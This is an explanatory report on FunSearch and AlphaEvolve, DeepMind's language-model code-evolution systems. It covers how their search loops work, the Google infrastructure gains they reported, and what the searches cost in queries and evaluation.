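# Do important AI-discovered optimizations need frontier resources? The evidence from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

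## What are FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, and how do they search for programs?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are systems that search for better programs through code evolution. A language model rewrites existing programs, an automatic test scores the results, and the better-scoring programs become material for the next rewrites. Google DeepMind published FunSearch in December 2023 and AlphaEvolve in May 2025.

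FunSearch drew attention mainly for a result in pure mathematics. AlphaEvolve produced savings in Google's data centers and in the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, people often cite it as a case of AI improving how AI is made. Whether many organizations could do the same, or only a few very rich ones, depends on the resources such a search requires.

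### Language models and evaluators

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, developers run huge quantities of text and computer code through the network and adjust the parameters until it predicts the next piece of text well. Training a leading model uses large clusters of accelerators, which are chips specialized for this kind of arithmetic. The parameters can then stay fixed while people use the model. Each use is called inference, in which a user supplies some text, called a prompt, and the model continues it.

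A single query to a model uses almost no computing compared with training the model, but a search sends thousands or millions of queries. The computing or money spent on them is the search's inference budget. Neither FunSearch nor AlphaEvolve retrains its model during the search, so a team using the method needs access to a trained model but not the resources to train one.

How easily a team gets that access depends on the model. A frontier model is among the most capable at the time, and its developer usually keeps the parameters private and sells access. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model. An open-source framework is published code for the search loop, separate from the model, and it may call either kind of model.

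Language models often write code that looks right but is wrong. Code evolution handles this with an evaluator, an automatic test that runs and scores each candidate program the model proposes. The method therefore works only on problems where a computer can grade an answer. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FunSearch, adds that the score should measure degrees of success, because a pass or fail doesn't show whether the search is getting closer. The paper puts theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope for this reason.

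### One turn of the search loop

A person first writes the evaluator and an initial program, which can be trivial. For FunSearch, the person usually also writes a skeleton, which is the fixed code around the one function that the system can change. The system then repeats the same loop.

The system keeps a database of the working candidate programs found so far. Each turn, it draws a parent, which is the program it will try to improve, and one or more other good programs as inspiration, then builds a prompt from them. FunSearch typically drew two programs, labeled the lower-scoring one version 0 and the higher-scoring one version 1, and ended the prompt with a header for version 2 with no body. The model then wrote the body.

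Next, the evaluator runs the new candidate on a set of test inputs. FunSearch did this in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no internet access and with limits on time and memory. It discarded candidates that crashed, exceeded the limits or gave invalid answers. It stored the others in the database with their scores, and later turns could build on them. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, the model's suggestions improve only marginally on what the database already contains, but FunSearch reaches new results by accumulating many of these small gains.

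The draw from the database is random but favors high scores. FunSearch grouped programs with identical scores on every test input into clusters, and chose cluster *i*, with score *s*ᵢ, with probability

P(*i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / T)

The temperature T sets how strongly the draw favors high-scoring clusters. At FunSearch's starting value of 0.1, a cluster that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. T falls toward zero as programs accumulate and resets after every 30,000, so the search alternates between drawing from a wider range of clusters and concentrating on the best ones. Within a cluster, shorter programs are more likely to be chosen.

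A search that keeps building on its best program so far can get stuck when every small change makes that program worse, even though a quite different program would do better. To guard against this, FunSearch evolved ten separate populations of programs, called islands. Every four hours it emptied the five islands whose best programs scored lowest and restarted each one from the top program of a surviving island. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports a test of this design on a combinatorial problem. The full system found a complete solution in two of five runs, while a version with a single island found none in five. The sample is small, but the full system also had the better average score.

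### A worked example: packing bins

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives. *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023) gives allocating computing jobs in data centers as a practical example, with jobs as the items and machines as the bins.

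Programmers commonly use two simple rules. First fit puts the item into the first bin with enough room. Best fit puts it into the bin that has the least room left but can still hold it.

The FunSearch researchers wrote a skeleton program that uses a scoring function to rank the bins for each arriving item, then places the item in the highest-ranked bin. FunSearch evolved only the scoring function, which began as the best-fit heuristic. The evaluator packed sets of training items with each candidate function and counted the bins used.

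One of the evolved functions, for bins of capacity 150 and items between 20 and 100, is simple enough to follow by hand. It bases a bin's priority only on the gap that would remain after the item goes in, and it favors very small or large gaps over those in between. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives, and two bins have room for it, with 55 and 100 units free. Best fit chooses the fuller bin and leaves a gap of 15, which will stay empty because no item is smaller than 20. The evolved function gives a gap of 15 a priority of 0.97 and a gap of 60 a priority of 0.99, so the item goes into the emptier bin. If a third bin had 45 units free, its gap of 5 would get a priority of 2, and the item would go there instead.

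The researchers ran a harder test with item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve that resembles the job sizes in many real scheduling problems. They measured each rule by the percentage by which the number of bins it used exceeded a calculated minimum, which no rule could beat even if it knew all the items in advance. On test sets of 10,000 items, first fit had an excess of 4.20% and best fit 3.90%. Ten separate FunSearch runs produced rules with an average excess of 0.44%, and all ten beat both standard rules. The best rule in the main paper reached 0.32%. For a load that needs at least 4,000 bins, an excess of 0.44% means about 18 extra bins, compared with 156 for best fit.

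These figures are solid for the items the researchers tested, but two later papers limit what one can conclude from them. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, analyzed the evolved rules and wrote a much simpler one by hand. It has two adjustable thresholds, which set how tight a tight fit must be and how much room a loose fit must leave. On the Weibull items it beat FunSearch's rule by 0.12% on average, and all their experiments, including the tuning, take a few minutes on a laptop. They acknowledge that knowing a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them find theirs. Even so, the result suggests that some of what a search discovers with a lot of computation can be found with much less once somebody knows where to look.

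The other difficulty is that the evolved rules are specialized for problems like those they were trained on. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested ten packing rules, five of them found by language-model searches, on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. Best fit ranked first overall. FunSearch's Weibull rule had the most excess bins of the ten in every collection. An operator whose jobs resemble the training items isn't harmed by this and may prefer a specialized rule. But that operator needs records of its own jobs to train on, and a good score on a public benchmark doesn't prove that a rule will produce savings elsewhere.

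### The cap set result

FunSearch's mathematical result also came from evolving a single function within a skeleton. Consider all lists of *n* numbers in which each number is 0, 1 or 2. For *n* = 2 there are nine such lists, which can be drawn as points in a three-by-three grid. A cap set is a set of these points with no three on a line, where lines that leave one side of the grid re-enter on the other. In arithmetic terms, no three different points in the set add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. A cap set in the three-by-three grid can have at most four points. Mathematicians want to know how large cap sets can get as the dimension *n* grows, but they know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6.

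Dimension 8 has 6,561 points, and far too many possible collections of them to check. The skeleton built a cap set greedily, adding at each step the highest-priority point that formed no line with points already in the set. FunSearch evolved the function that assigned the priorities, starting from a version that treated all points alike. It found a function that yields a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known in dimension 8. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

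Because FunSearch outputs a program, the researchers could read it and use what they learned to improve the search. They did this for the cap set capacity, which describes how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension. An early FunSearch program raised the proven lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed a symmetry in that program's code and rewrote the skeleton to search only among symmetric solutions. The narrower search raised the bound to 2.2202, so most of the gain came after a human insight. The lower bound is still far below the known upper bound of 2.756.

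### What AlphaEvolve changed

AlphaEvolve keeps the loop and loosens most of the restrictions on it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper on the system, compare its typical use with FunSearch's:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code open to change | one function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
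| Evaluation of one candidate | up to 20 minutes on one ordinary processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Goals | one metric | several metrics at once |
| Content of the prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs plus background material and feedback |

With AlphaEvolve, an engineer can take an existing program and mark the blocks that the search may alter. The unmarked code serves as the skeleton. The model usually produces search-and-replace edits. Each edit contains an exact copy of a stretch of the current code and its replacement, and the system applies the edits to the parent program to make the new candidate. For very short programs, the model can rewrite the whole block instead. In a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, a chain of 15 such changes altered a numerical program's optimizer, its starting values and the loss function that measured its errors. FunSearch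 could not have made such coordinated changes because it was confined to a single function.

Longer evaluations make it possible to work on new kinds of problems. An evaluator can now train a small machine-learning model and measure how well it learns, or time a kernel, a small program that carries out one heavy operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an accelerator. Longer evaluations also increase the computing needed to run and score candidates, which for some problems may match or exceed the computing needed to query the model.

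The evaluation cascade reduces the computing time spent on evaluation. The user arranges tests in order of difficulty, and a candidate moves on to the next test only if it has done well enough on the earlier ones. If a full evaluation takes an hour and a one-minute test rejects nine candidates in ten, evaluating a hundred candidates takes less than 12 hours of computing instead of 100. A short test may reject a program that would have done well on the full evaluation, so designing a good cascade takes some knowledge of the problem.

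Scoring on several metrics suits engineering, where a chip designer, for example, wants a circuit that is smaller and uses less power. Novikov and colleagues found that extra metrics often improved results even when they cared about only one. They suggest this may be because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples to work from.

The prompts can include earlier programs and their results, as well as instructions, equations and relevant papers. The model can also suggest changes to its own instructions, which evolve in a separate database. Two Gemini models share the work of rewriting programs. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the faster model provides breadth and the more powerful one provides depth.

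Google DeepMind's May update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system's algorithms as in use across critical parts of Google's infrastructure. Google also sells access to the system. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* in December 2025, and the service became generally available in July 2026.

### What it would mean to need frontier resources

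An optimization is consequential if it measurably saves computing time, energy, money or engineering labor on a system in real use. An AlphaEvolve scheduling rule qualifies because Google used it to recover 0.7% of its computing capacity. The 512-point cap set is a real discovery, but it does not meet this definition, and neither does a lower bin count on simulated items.

"Frontier resources" here means three things: a frontier model, a very large inference budget, and a leading AI company's private data, hardware and fleet. These often come together, but a search could depend heavily on one and hardly at all on the others. Whether important optimizations need frontier resources is therefore three separate questions, each with different evidence.

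One part of the question is how large an inference budget a search needs. If a search reaches a comparable result with a few hundred queries, or for a few dollars, then a large budget was convenient but not necessary. Evaluation is a separate cost, because a search can make few model queries and still occupy expensive chips for days.

The language model is another part of the system. The cleanest way to test how much it matters is to replace a frontier model with a smaller or open-weight one, keep the evaluator and the rest of the loop the same, and compare the scores. Comparisons between whole systems are weaker evidence because their prompts, starting programs and budgets usually differ too.

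The surrounding infrastructure is the hardest part for outsiders to test. It includes the records engineers use to build a realistic evaluator, the hardware that runs the candidates, and the people who know which code is worth improving. It also includes the deployment base, meaning the machines, training runs or users that an optimization applies to. A program that cuts computing costs by 1% saves a thousand times as much on a million machines as on a thousand similar ones, but the search for it costs the same.

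## What did AlphaEvolve improve at Google, and by how much?

Google has published two AlphaEvolve results with a measured gain in daily use. One is a rule for placing jobs in its data centers, and the other is a faster way to run a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. Each of the other results lacks either a published saving or a reported deployment.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported gain | Compared with | Status |
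|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling | 0.7% of the fleet's computing recovered | previous production rule | in use across the fleet |
| Gemini matrix kernel | kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | rule written by experts | in use in training |
| TPU arithmetic circuit | no figure | existing circuit | part of an upcoming chip |
| Spanner database | write amplification down 20% | not stated | apparently in use, extent unknown |
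| FlashAttention kernel | 32% faster | the compiler's own output | demonstrated |
| Cache replacement | 5.3% more instructions per clock cycle | best earlier policy | simulated |
| Size of compiled programs | 8.79% smaller | standard compiler rule | tested on production programs, no rollout described |

### Scheduling jobs in the data centers

Borg, the software that runs Google's data centers, assigns each incoming computing job to a machine. Each job needs both processor capacity and memory, so a machine that runs out of one can't accept another job, even if it has plenty of the other. Engineers call the unused capacity stranded resources. Google has paid for it but can't use it until a running job finishes.

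The task is online bin packing with two capacities per bin instead of one. Borg first finds the machines that can run a job. A scoring function then ranks those machines, and Borg picks the highest-ranked one, subject to some other objectives. AlphaEvolve rewrote only the scoring function, starting from the version in production. A bad candidate function could therefore waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine that couldn't run it.

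As the evaluator, the team used a simulator of Google's data centers, fed with historical snapshots of jobs and capacity from across the fleet. The rule that Novikov and colleagues print as the outcome is short:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The machine with the highest score, meaning the least negative one, gets the job. Take an invented job that needs 8 cores and 16 GB of memory, and three machines that could run it:

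| Free before the job | c | m | Score | Free after the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cores, 80 GB | 0.8 | 0.2 | −5.25 | 2 cores, 64 GB |
| 16 cores, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 8 cores, 16 GB |
| 40 cores, 80 GB | 0.2 | 0.2 | −2.4 | 32 cores, 64 GB |

The two ratios, m/c and c/m, penalize imbalance. They add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of processor and memory, and to more than 2 otherwise. The 10-core machine scores worst because the job would use most of its cores, leaving only two for the remaining 64 GB of memory. The plain terms c and m favor machines with more room, so the 40-core machine scores better than the 16-core one. Best fit does the opposite and favors the fullest bin.

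Balance matters more than room because c and m add up to at most 2 on any machine that can hold the job, while the ratios between them can grow without limit. Once one share is about 3.7 times the other, a machine ranks below every perfectly balanced machine that can hold the job, even one the job would fill completely.

The same preference helps use leftover capacity. Suppose a machine has 2 cores and 64 GB free, and a job arrives that needs 1 core and 32 GB. The job would take half of each, for a score of −3.0. On the machine with 40 cores and 80 GB free, it would score about −16.5, because it would take 40% of the free memory but only 2.5% of the free cores. The job therefore goes to the first machine, which has more free memory per free core.

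Before deploying the rule, the team tested it on recent workloads that the search had not used, and it again beat the production rule. Google then rolled it out to the entire fleet. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule continuously recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. An early version of AlphaEvolve found the rule. In the May 2025 announcement, Novikov and colleagues said the rule had been in production for over a year, so the search must have finished by the spring of 2024.

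Google had also tried deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error. The team preferred the evolved rule because it performed better and because engineers can read it, debug it and predict what it will do.

The Borg result has the most complete evidence of any AlphaEvolve result, since the gain found in simulation also appeared in a test on new data and in measurements on live machines. Outsiders still can't verify the size of the gain, because Google has not published the old rule, the method of measurement or the variation around the 0.7% average. It is also unclear how much a good engineer could have gained by hand. Herrmann and Pallez beat a FunSearch packing rule with a simpler one of their own, and the Borg rule is also simple, with four terms and no tuned constants.

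### The kernel in Gemini's training

Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices on accelerators such as Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). A chip's fast memory is too small to hold these matrices whole, so the kernel cuts the multiplication into blocks, called tiles, and works through them one after another. The tile size determines how often the chip must fetch the same numbers again.

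In a simplified count, the chip multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices using square tiles of side *t*. Each tile of the answer uses *t* rows of one matrix and *t* columns of the other, or 2*nt* numbers. The answer has (*n*/*t*)² tiles, so the chip fetches 2*n*³/*t* numbers in total, and doubling *t* halves the amount of data fetched. But larger tiles take up more of the fast memory, and a size that doesn't fit the chip's multiplication unit evenly can leave part of it idle. The best tile size also depends on the operations around the kernel and on details of the compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip.

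AlphaEvolve evolved a heuristic that picks a tile size for matrices of any shape. Engineers could write such a heuristic themselves, but that required expert knowledge of both the kernel and the chip. They could also let a program try many sizes and keep the fastest, but they had to repeat this whenever the shape of the matrices changed, which interrupted research.

The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs. Tiling changes the order of the work but not the mathematical operation, so candidates could make the kernel slow but not wrong. For realistic test cases, the team automatically collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users worked with. Half of the shapes guided the search, and the rest were used to test whether the heuristic worked on shapes it had not been tuned for.

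Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve's heuristic gave an average speedup of 23% over the one experts had designed, and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. They give no separate speedup for the held-out shapes. Google put AlphaEvolve's heuristic into production.

Together, the two figures reveal how much of the training time the kernel took. A kernel that runs 23% faster finishes the same work in 1/1.23 of the time, or about 81%, so it saves about 19% of its own running time. If *f* is the kernel's former share of training time, and the whole saving came from this kernel, then

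*f* × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01, which gives *f* ≈ 0.053

The kernel therefore accounted for about 5% of training time. Both published figures are rounded, and a true reduction in training time of between 0.5% and 1.5% would put the share between roughly 3% and 8%. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the kernel infinitely fast, training time would have fallen by only about 5%.

The search also saved engineering labor, though Google's accounts differ on how much. In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues compare days of automated experiments with several months of dedicated engineering, but in the announcement the comparison is with weeks of expert effort.

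The team describes the deployment as Gemini optimizing its own training, because Gemini models wrote the candidate programs. The change speeds up the training arithmetic but doesn't alter what Gemini learns, so any benefit to later models comes from the computing and engineering time it frees.

### A chip circuit and compiled code

The third infrastructure result from 2025 concerned the design of the TPU itself. Engineers describe a chip's logic in a language such as Verilog, and synthesis tools convert the description into a network of logic gates. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit, aiming to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing its function.

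AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit that chip designers had already optimized heavily. The TPU designers confirmed that the rewrite was correct, and Google integrated it into an upcoming chip. However, the AlphaEvolve paper reports that synthesis tools independently found the same improvement later in the design process, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway. AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it earlier, in code that engineers read and maintain. The paper gives no figure for the area or power saved. Deployment alone is therefore weak evidence that an optimization was important.

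The FlashAttention result is the opposite, a large measured speedup with no reported deployment. FlashAttention is a widely used kernel for computing attention, the operation that lets a transformer relate each part of its input to the others. Transformers are the neural networks behind most language models. Google's machine-learning compiler, XLA, translates an engineer's code through a series of intermediate versions, each closer to what the hardware runs. These versions exist for debugging, and engineers don't normally edit them.

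AlphaEvolve directly edited the code for a transformer that Google describes as highly impactful and runs at scale on GPUs, the most common type of accelerator. Candidate versions could change any step of the computation, so they could easily break it. The evaluator therefore compared each candidate's output with the original code's on random inputs, and human experts checked that the final version was correct for every possible input.

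AlphaEvolve made the attention kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster. The combined speedup must be between those figures, and the speedup for the whole model is smaller because a transformer does much besides attention. Novikov and colleagues write in the announcement that such work enables future savings in computing and energy, but they don't report that Google deployed the faster code.

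### The results reported in May 2026

In the May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues list more improvements than Google had a year earlier, but give less detail about each. They describe AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, says AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the new chips. The 2025 change simply removed unnecessary bits, which doesn't sound counterintuitive, so he may mean a different circuit. The update doesn't identify the circuit or give the size of the saving.

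The gain is clearer in Spanner, Google's distributed database, where AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification by 20%. Write amplification is the ratio of data physically written to data users asked to write. Spanner may write the same record several times because it first writes new data into sorted files and later merges those files, a process called compaction. AlphaEvolve lowered the ratio by refining the heuristics that control compaction. If storing one gigabyte used to require writing ten, it would now require writing eight.

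The overall benefit to Spanner is harder to judge because Google has published only the effect on writes. Compaction merges files, and doing it less often reduces writes but can slow reads and leave outdated copies taking up space. Google also hasn't described the evaluator or said how widely it deployed the change. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) cites the Spanner result as an example of AlphaEvolve's role in Google's own infrastructure, which suggests that the change is in real use. The only new figures in this July post are from cloud customers' results.

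The update's two other infrastructure claims are about cache replacement and software size. It doesn't cite a paper for either, but its wording, its numbers and the people it credits match two research papers from early 2026, which give much more detail.

#### Cache replacement

According to the May update, AlphaEvolve found better cache replacement policies in two days, work that had previously taken people months. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of data a processor is likely to need again, and a replacement policy is the rule for what to remove when the cache is full. The simplest common policy, least recently used, removes whatever has gone unused the longest.

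The underlying work appears to be *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which connected AlphaEvolve to a processor simulator called ChampSim. Each candidate was a replacement policy written in C++, scored mainly by the number of instructions the simulated processor completed per clock cycle. The tests ran public recordings of Google workloads on four simulated cores.

When the processor also fetched data ahead of time, the policy from a two-day search scored 8.2% higher than the least-recently-used policy. The best earlier policy scored 2.9% higher, and the paper's headline gain of 5.3% is the difference between the two.

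Part of that margin exists because researchers had done little work on these workloads. Mockingjay, the leading policy on an older benchmark called SPEC 2006, performed 9.5% worse than the least-recently-used policy on the Google recordings. On SPEC 2006, where specialists had competed for years, AlphaEvolve's policy beat Mockingjay by only 0.9% after 18 days of searching. Gupta and colleagues point out that Mockingjay had beaten its predecessor by a similar margin, and they estimate that people took three to five times as long to develop the earlier policies.

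One candidate appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4% because of a flaw in the simulator, ChampSim. Certain writes could vanish instead of reaching main memory, which reduced the simulated processor's work considerably. ChampSim had a check against this, but the compiler removed the check when the researchers built the simulator to run fast. The researchers found the flaw and described it in the paper.

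ChampSim also can't check whether a policy would fit the area and speed limits of a real chip, so people had to judge that. Gupta and colleagues don't report any chip that uses their policies. The later *ArchAgent v2* (2026) applies their system to data prefetching, which means loading data before the processor requests it.

#### The size of compiled programs

The May update credits AlphaEvolve with "insights" for compiler strategies that reduced the storage footprint of software by nearly 9%. This matches the 8.79% reported in *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to improve LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler.

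AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to decide when the LLVM compiler should inline a function, which means replacing a call to the function with a copy of its code. Copying a function into many places makes a program larger. But if a function has only one caller, inlining it removes both the call and the separate function, so the program shrinks. For each candidate rule, the evaluator rebuilt the compiler, compiled an internal Google search application and measured the size of the result. LLVM checked separately whether each inlining was legal, so a bad rule could make the program larger but couldn't break it.

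The best rule has 143 lines of code, while LLVM's hand-written version has 2,115. Chen and colleagues then tried the 143-line rule on more than ten other production programs, which were 8.79% smaller on average than with LLVM's standard rule.

Google, however, was already using a neural network to make inlining decisions, and on the same programs the network reduced size by 8.52% compared with the standard rule. A program that takes up 100 MB under the standard rule would take up 91.48 MB with the network and 91.21 MB with the evolved rule, a further reduction of 0.3%. "Nearly 9%" is accurate as a comparison with the standard compiler, but it greatly overstates the improvement for any program that already used the network.

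The evolved rule is more practical than a neural network because it is ordinary code, which engineers can read and ship without building a network into the compiler. It also performed consistently over time, reducing the search application's size by 5.75% to 5.95% on four monthly snapshots. These reductions were slightly larger than those from the neural network, which Google had trained about two years earlier.

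In slides hosted by LLVM (2025), the Google team called the code ready to deploy with minimal manual work. Chen and colleagues also describe it as deployable, but they don't report a rollout. The May update reports that the new strategies reduced the footprint of software, but it doesn't name the software or the baseline.

Chen and colleagues also tried to make programs faster by improving inlining and register allocation, two problems engineers had already spent decades on. The gains were much smaller. Their best inlining rule for speed beat LLVM's standard rule by 0.61%, using the compiler itself as the test program. For register allocation, which decides which values a program keeps in the processor's fastest storage, the evolved rule was 0.15% behind the hand-written one.

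### A newer system for kernels

*Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* (Voss, 2026) describes a later Google system, separate from AlphaEvolve, in which language models rewrite TPU kernels using feedback from the compiler. On eight production kernels, it achieved an average speedup of 2.32 times over human-written versions. That is far more than the 23% AlphaEvolve achieved on Gemini's matrix kernel, but the kernels and baselines were different. AlphaEvolve also changed only the choice of tile sizes, for which experts had already designed a heuristic.

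## How much computing do the searches themselves use?

Google has reported what several AlphaEvolve optimizations save, but not how much computing it used to find them. The published figures on how much computing searches use come from FunSearch, from AlphaEvolve's work on mathematics and games, and from outside researchers who logged their own runs.

### FunSearch's two million programs

FunSearch generated and tested about two million programs to find one large admissible set, a collection of vectors that mathematicians use to build cap sets in high dimensions. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimated the resources needed to repeat a search of that size with StarCoder-15B, an open-weight model with 15 billion parameters. They assumed 15 copies of the model, each running on an A100 data-center accelerator, and five ordinary servers with 32 evaluators each to test the programs. The search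 would take two days, cost $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud and use 250 to 500 kWh of electricity, about 0.5% of the energy used to train StarCoder.

The price covers queries and evaluation together, but the hardware for each is listed separately. The 15 accelerators handling queries would run for 48 hours each, a total of 720 hours, or about 1.3 seconds per program. The 160 evaluators would run for a total of 7,680 hours, or about 14 seconds per program. A dollar would pay for generating and testing roughly 1,400 to 2,500 programs.

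The estimate covers a certain number of attempts, and repeating that many may not produce the same result. The successful runs used Codey, a Google model, and none of five runs with StarCoder found the complete set.

Conventional methods can use more computing and still fail. The FunSearch team also gave the admissible-set problem to a leading general-purpose solver. For each size of set and each way of stating the problem, they ran 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each, a total of more than 51,000 solver-hours. The solver failed to find the two largest sets, both of which FunSearch found, even with extra constraints that mathematicians had worked out by hand.

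### How failed runs multiply the cost

A search that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* runs on average. FunSearch found the 512-point cap set in 4 of 140 runs, an average of 35 runs per success.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues give no price for a cap set run. As an illustration, suppose each one cost the same $800 to $1,400 as the admissible-set search, which was a different problem. All 140 runs would then cost $112,000 to $196,000, or $28,000 to $49,000 per success. A team starting from scratch couldn't count on average luck. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, it would need

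ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 4/140) ≈ 104 runs

at a cost of about $83,000 to $146,000. For the admissible set, where two of five runs succeeded, six runs would give the same assurance for $4,800 to $8,400.

The number of searches needed also depends on what counts as success. The team ran 15 searches on three versions of the admissible-set problem. Several didn't find the complete set, but all 15 improved on the previous lower bound for the cap set capacity. All ten bin-packing searches also beat the standard rules. An engineer who only needs something better than the current program may need far fewer searches than a mathematician who wants a particular record.

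### AlphaEvolve's shift from queries to evaluation

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of language-model samples, whereas FunSearch used millions. Google's cloud customers have run searches of that size or smaller. According to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, the payments company Klarna tested nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, a group at Old Dominion University tested about 500, and the retailer Coolblue ran 200 iterations.

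Each AlphaEvolve sample costs more than a FunSearch sample because the prompts are longer and the models larger. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Output tokens, which the model writes, are priced higher than input tokens, which make up the prompt. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare token count for a search built on AlphaEvolve. The search used about 300 million input tokens and 550 million output tokens for some 6,400 candidates. At list prices for Gemini 3.5 Flash, that would cost roughly $5,400, or 84 cents per candidate.

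Because AlphaEvolve needs fewer candidates, it can spend much longer evaluating each one. Novikov and colleagues put the feasible limit at around 100 compute-hours per evaluation. A search that tested 1,000 candidates at that limit would use 100,000 compute-hours, or one machine running for more than 11 years. With 1,000 machines, it would take about four days.

FunSearch's estimate of at most $1,400 for 720 accelerator-hours and the servers implies that an A100 cost less than $2 an hour in 2023. At a rough price of $2 an hour, the 100,000 hours of evaluation would cost $200,000 if they all ran on A100s. The queries for 1,000 candidates would cost about $840 at Li and colleagues' average. In this extreme case, evaluation would cost more than 200 times as much as inference.

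The evaluation cascade, which drops weak candidates after short tests, can remove most of that expense. With three stages that take *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ hours, and with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of candidates passing the first two, the average cost per candidate is

*c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*c*₃

Suppose the stages take 1, 10 and 100 hours, a tenth of candidates pass the first, and a fifth of those pass the second. Each candidate then takes an average of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours, so 1,000 candidates need 4,000 hours, compared with 100,000 if all went straight to the last stage. The saving depends heavily on how well the early tests screen out weak candidates. If half of the candidates passed the first stage, the average would rise to 16 hours.

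Many evaluations are far shorter than 100 hours. In much of AlphaEvolve's mathematical work, each candidate is a search program with a fixed time limit. Novikov and colleagues give 1,000 seconds as an example. Testing 5,000 programs at that limit takes about 1,400 hours. This makes good use of compute-intensive queries, because one query produces a program that can check millions of possible solutions with little computing per solution.

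### Paying for speed

Some of the computing used in a large search may speed up the result without improving it. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on a problem about an inequality in mathematical analysis, using 2, 5, 10 or 20 parallel threads. Each thread queried the model and tested programs semi-independently, but the threads shared their best results. The researchers averaged results over 100 experiments with 2 threads and fewer at each higher setting, down to 10 with 20 threads.

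The results were noisy, but runs with 20 threads consistently beat the best published bound much sooner than runs with 2. They also used more queries in total. For example, if ten times as many threads reached the bound five times as fast, they would use twice as many queries. The larger runs probably needed more queries because threads working at the same time can't build on improvements that the others haven't finished.

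The computing needed for evaluation rises with the number of queries, because every candidate gets the same time limit. Georgiev and colleagues therefore recommend running fewer threads for longer to save money. On this easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to do many runs with a small model, which cost a few dollars in queries.

### The price of a typical run in 2026

The most detailed public figures are for open-source frameworks. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, logged 121 runs of four frameworks on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. A typical run of 100 iterations produced about 100 programs, made 134 calls to the model, and used 1.7 million input tokens and about 535,000 output tokens. Calls outnumber programs because frameworks also query the model for other purposes and retry after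 failures.

Current list prices turn those counts into dollars. For an open-weight model, take DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, used for code evolution at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. These are off-peak rates, and DeepSeek (2026) charges twice as much at peak hours. For a frontier model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40. A typical run then costs

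- 1.7 × $0.15 + 0.535 × $0.60 ≈ $0.58 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash
- 1.7 × $8 + 0.535 × $40 ≈ $35 with Claude Fable 5.2

Some runs used several times as many tokens. The table shows the cost of the median, upper-quartile and maximum token counts. Pelleriti and colleagues report these separately for input and output, so the last row may combine the input count from one run with the output count from another.

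| Token use per run | Input tokens | Output tokens | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1.7 million | 0.54 million | $0.58 | $35 |
| Upper quartile | 3.3 million | 0.81 million | $0.98 | $59 |
| Maximum | 7.3 million | 2.7 million | $2.72 | $166 |

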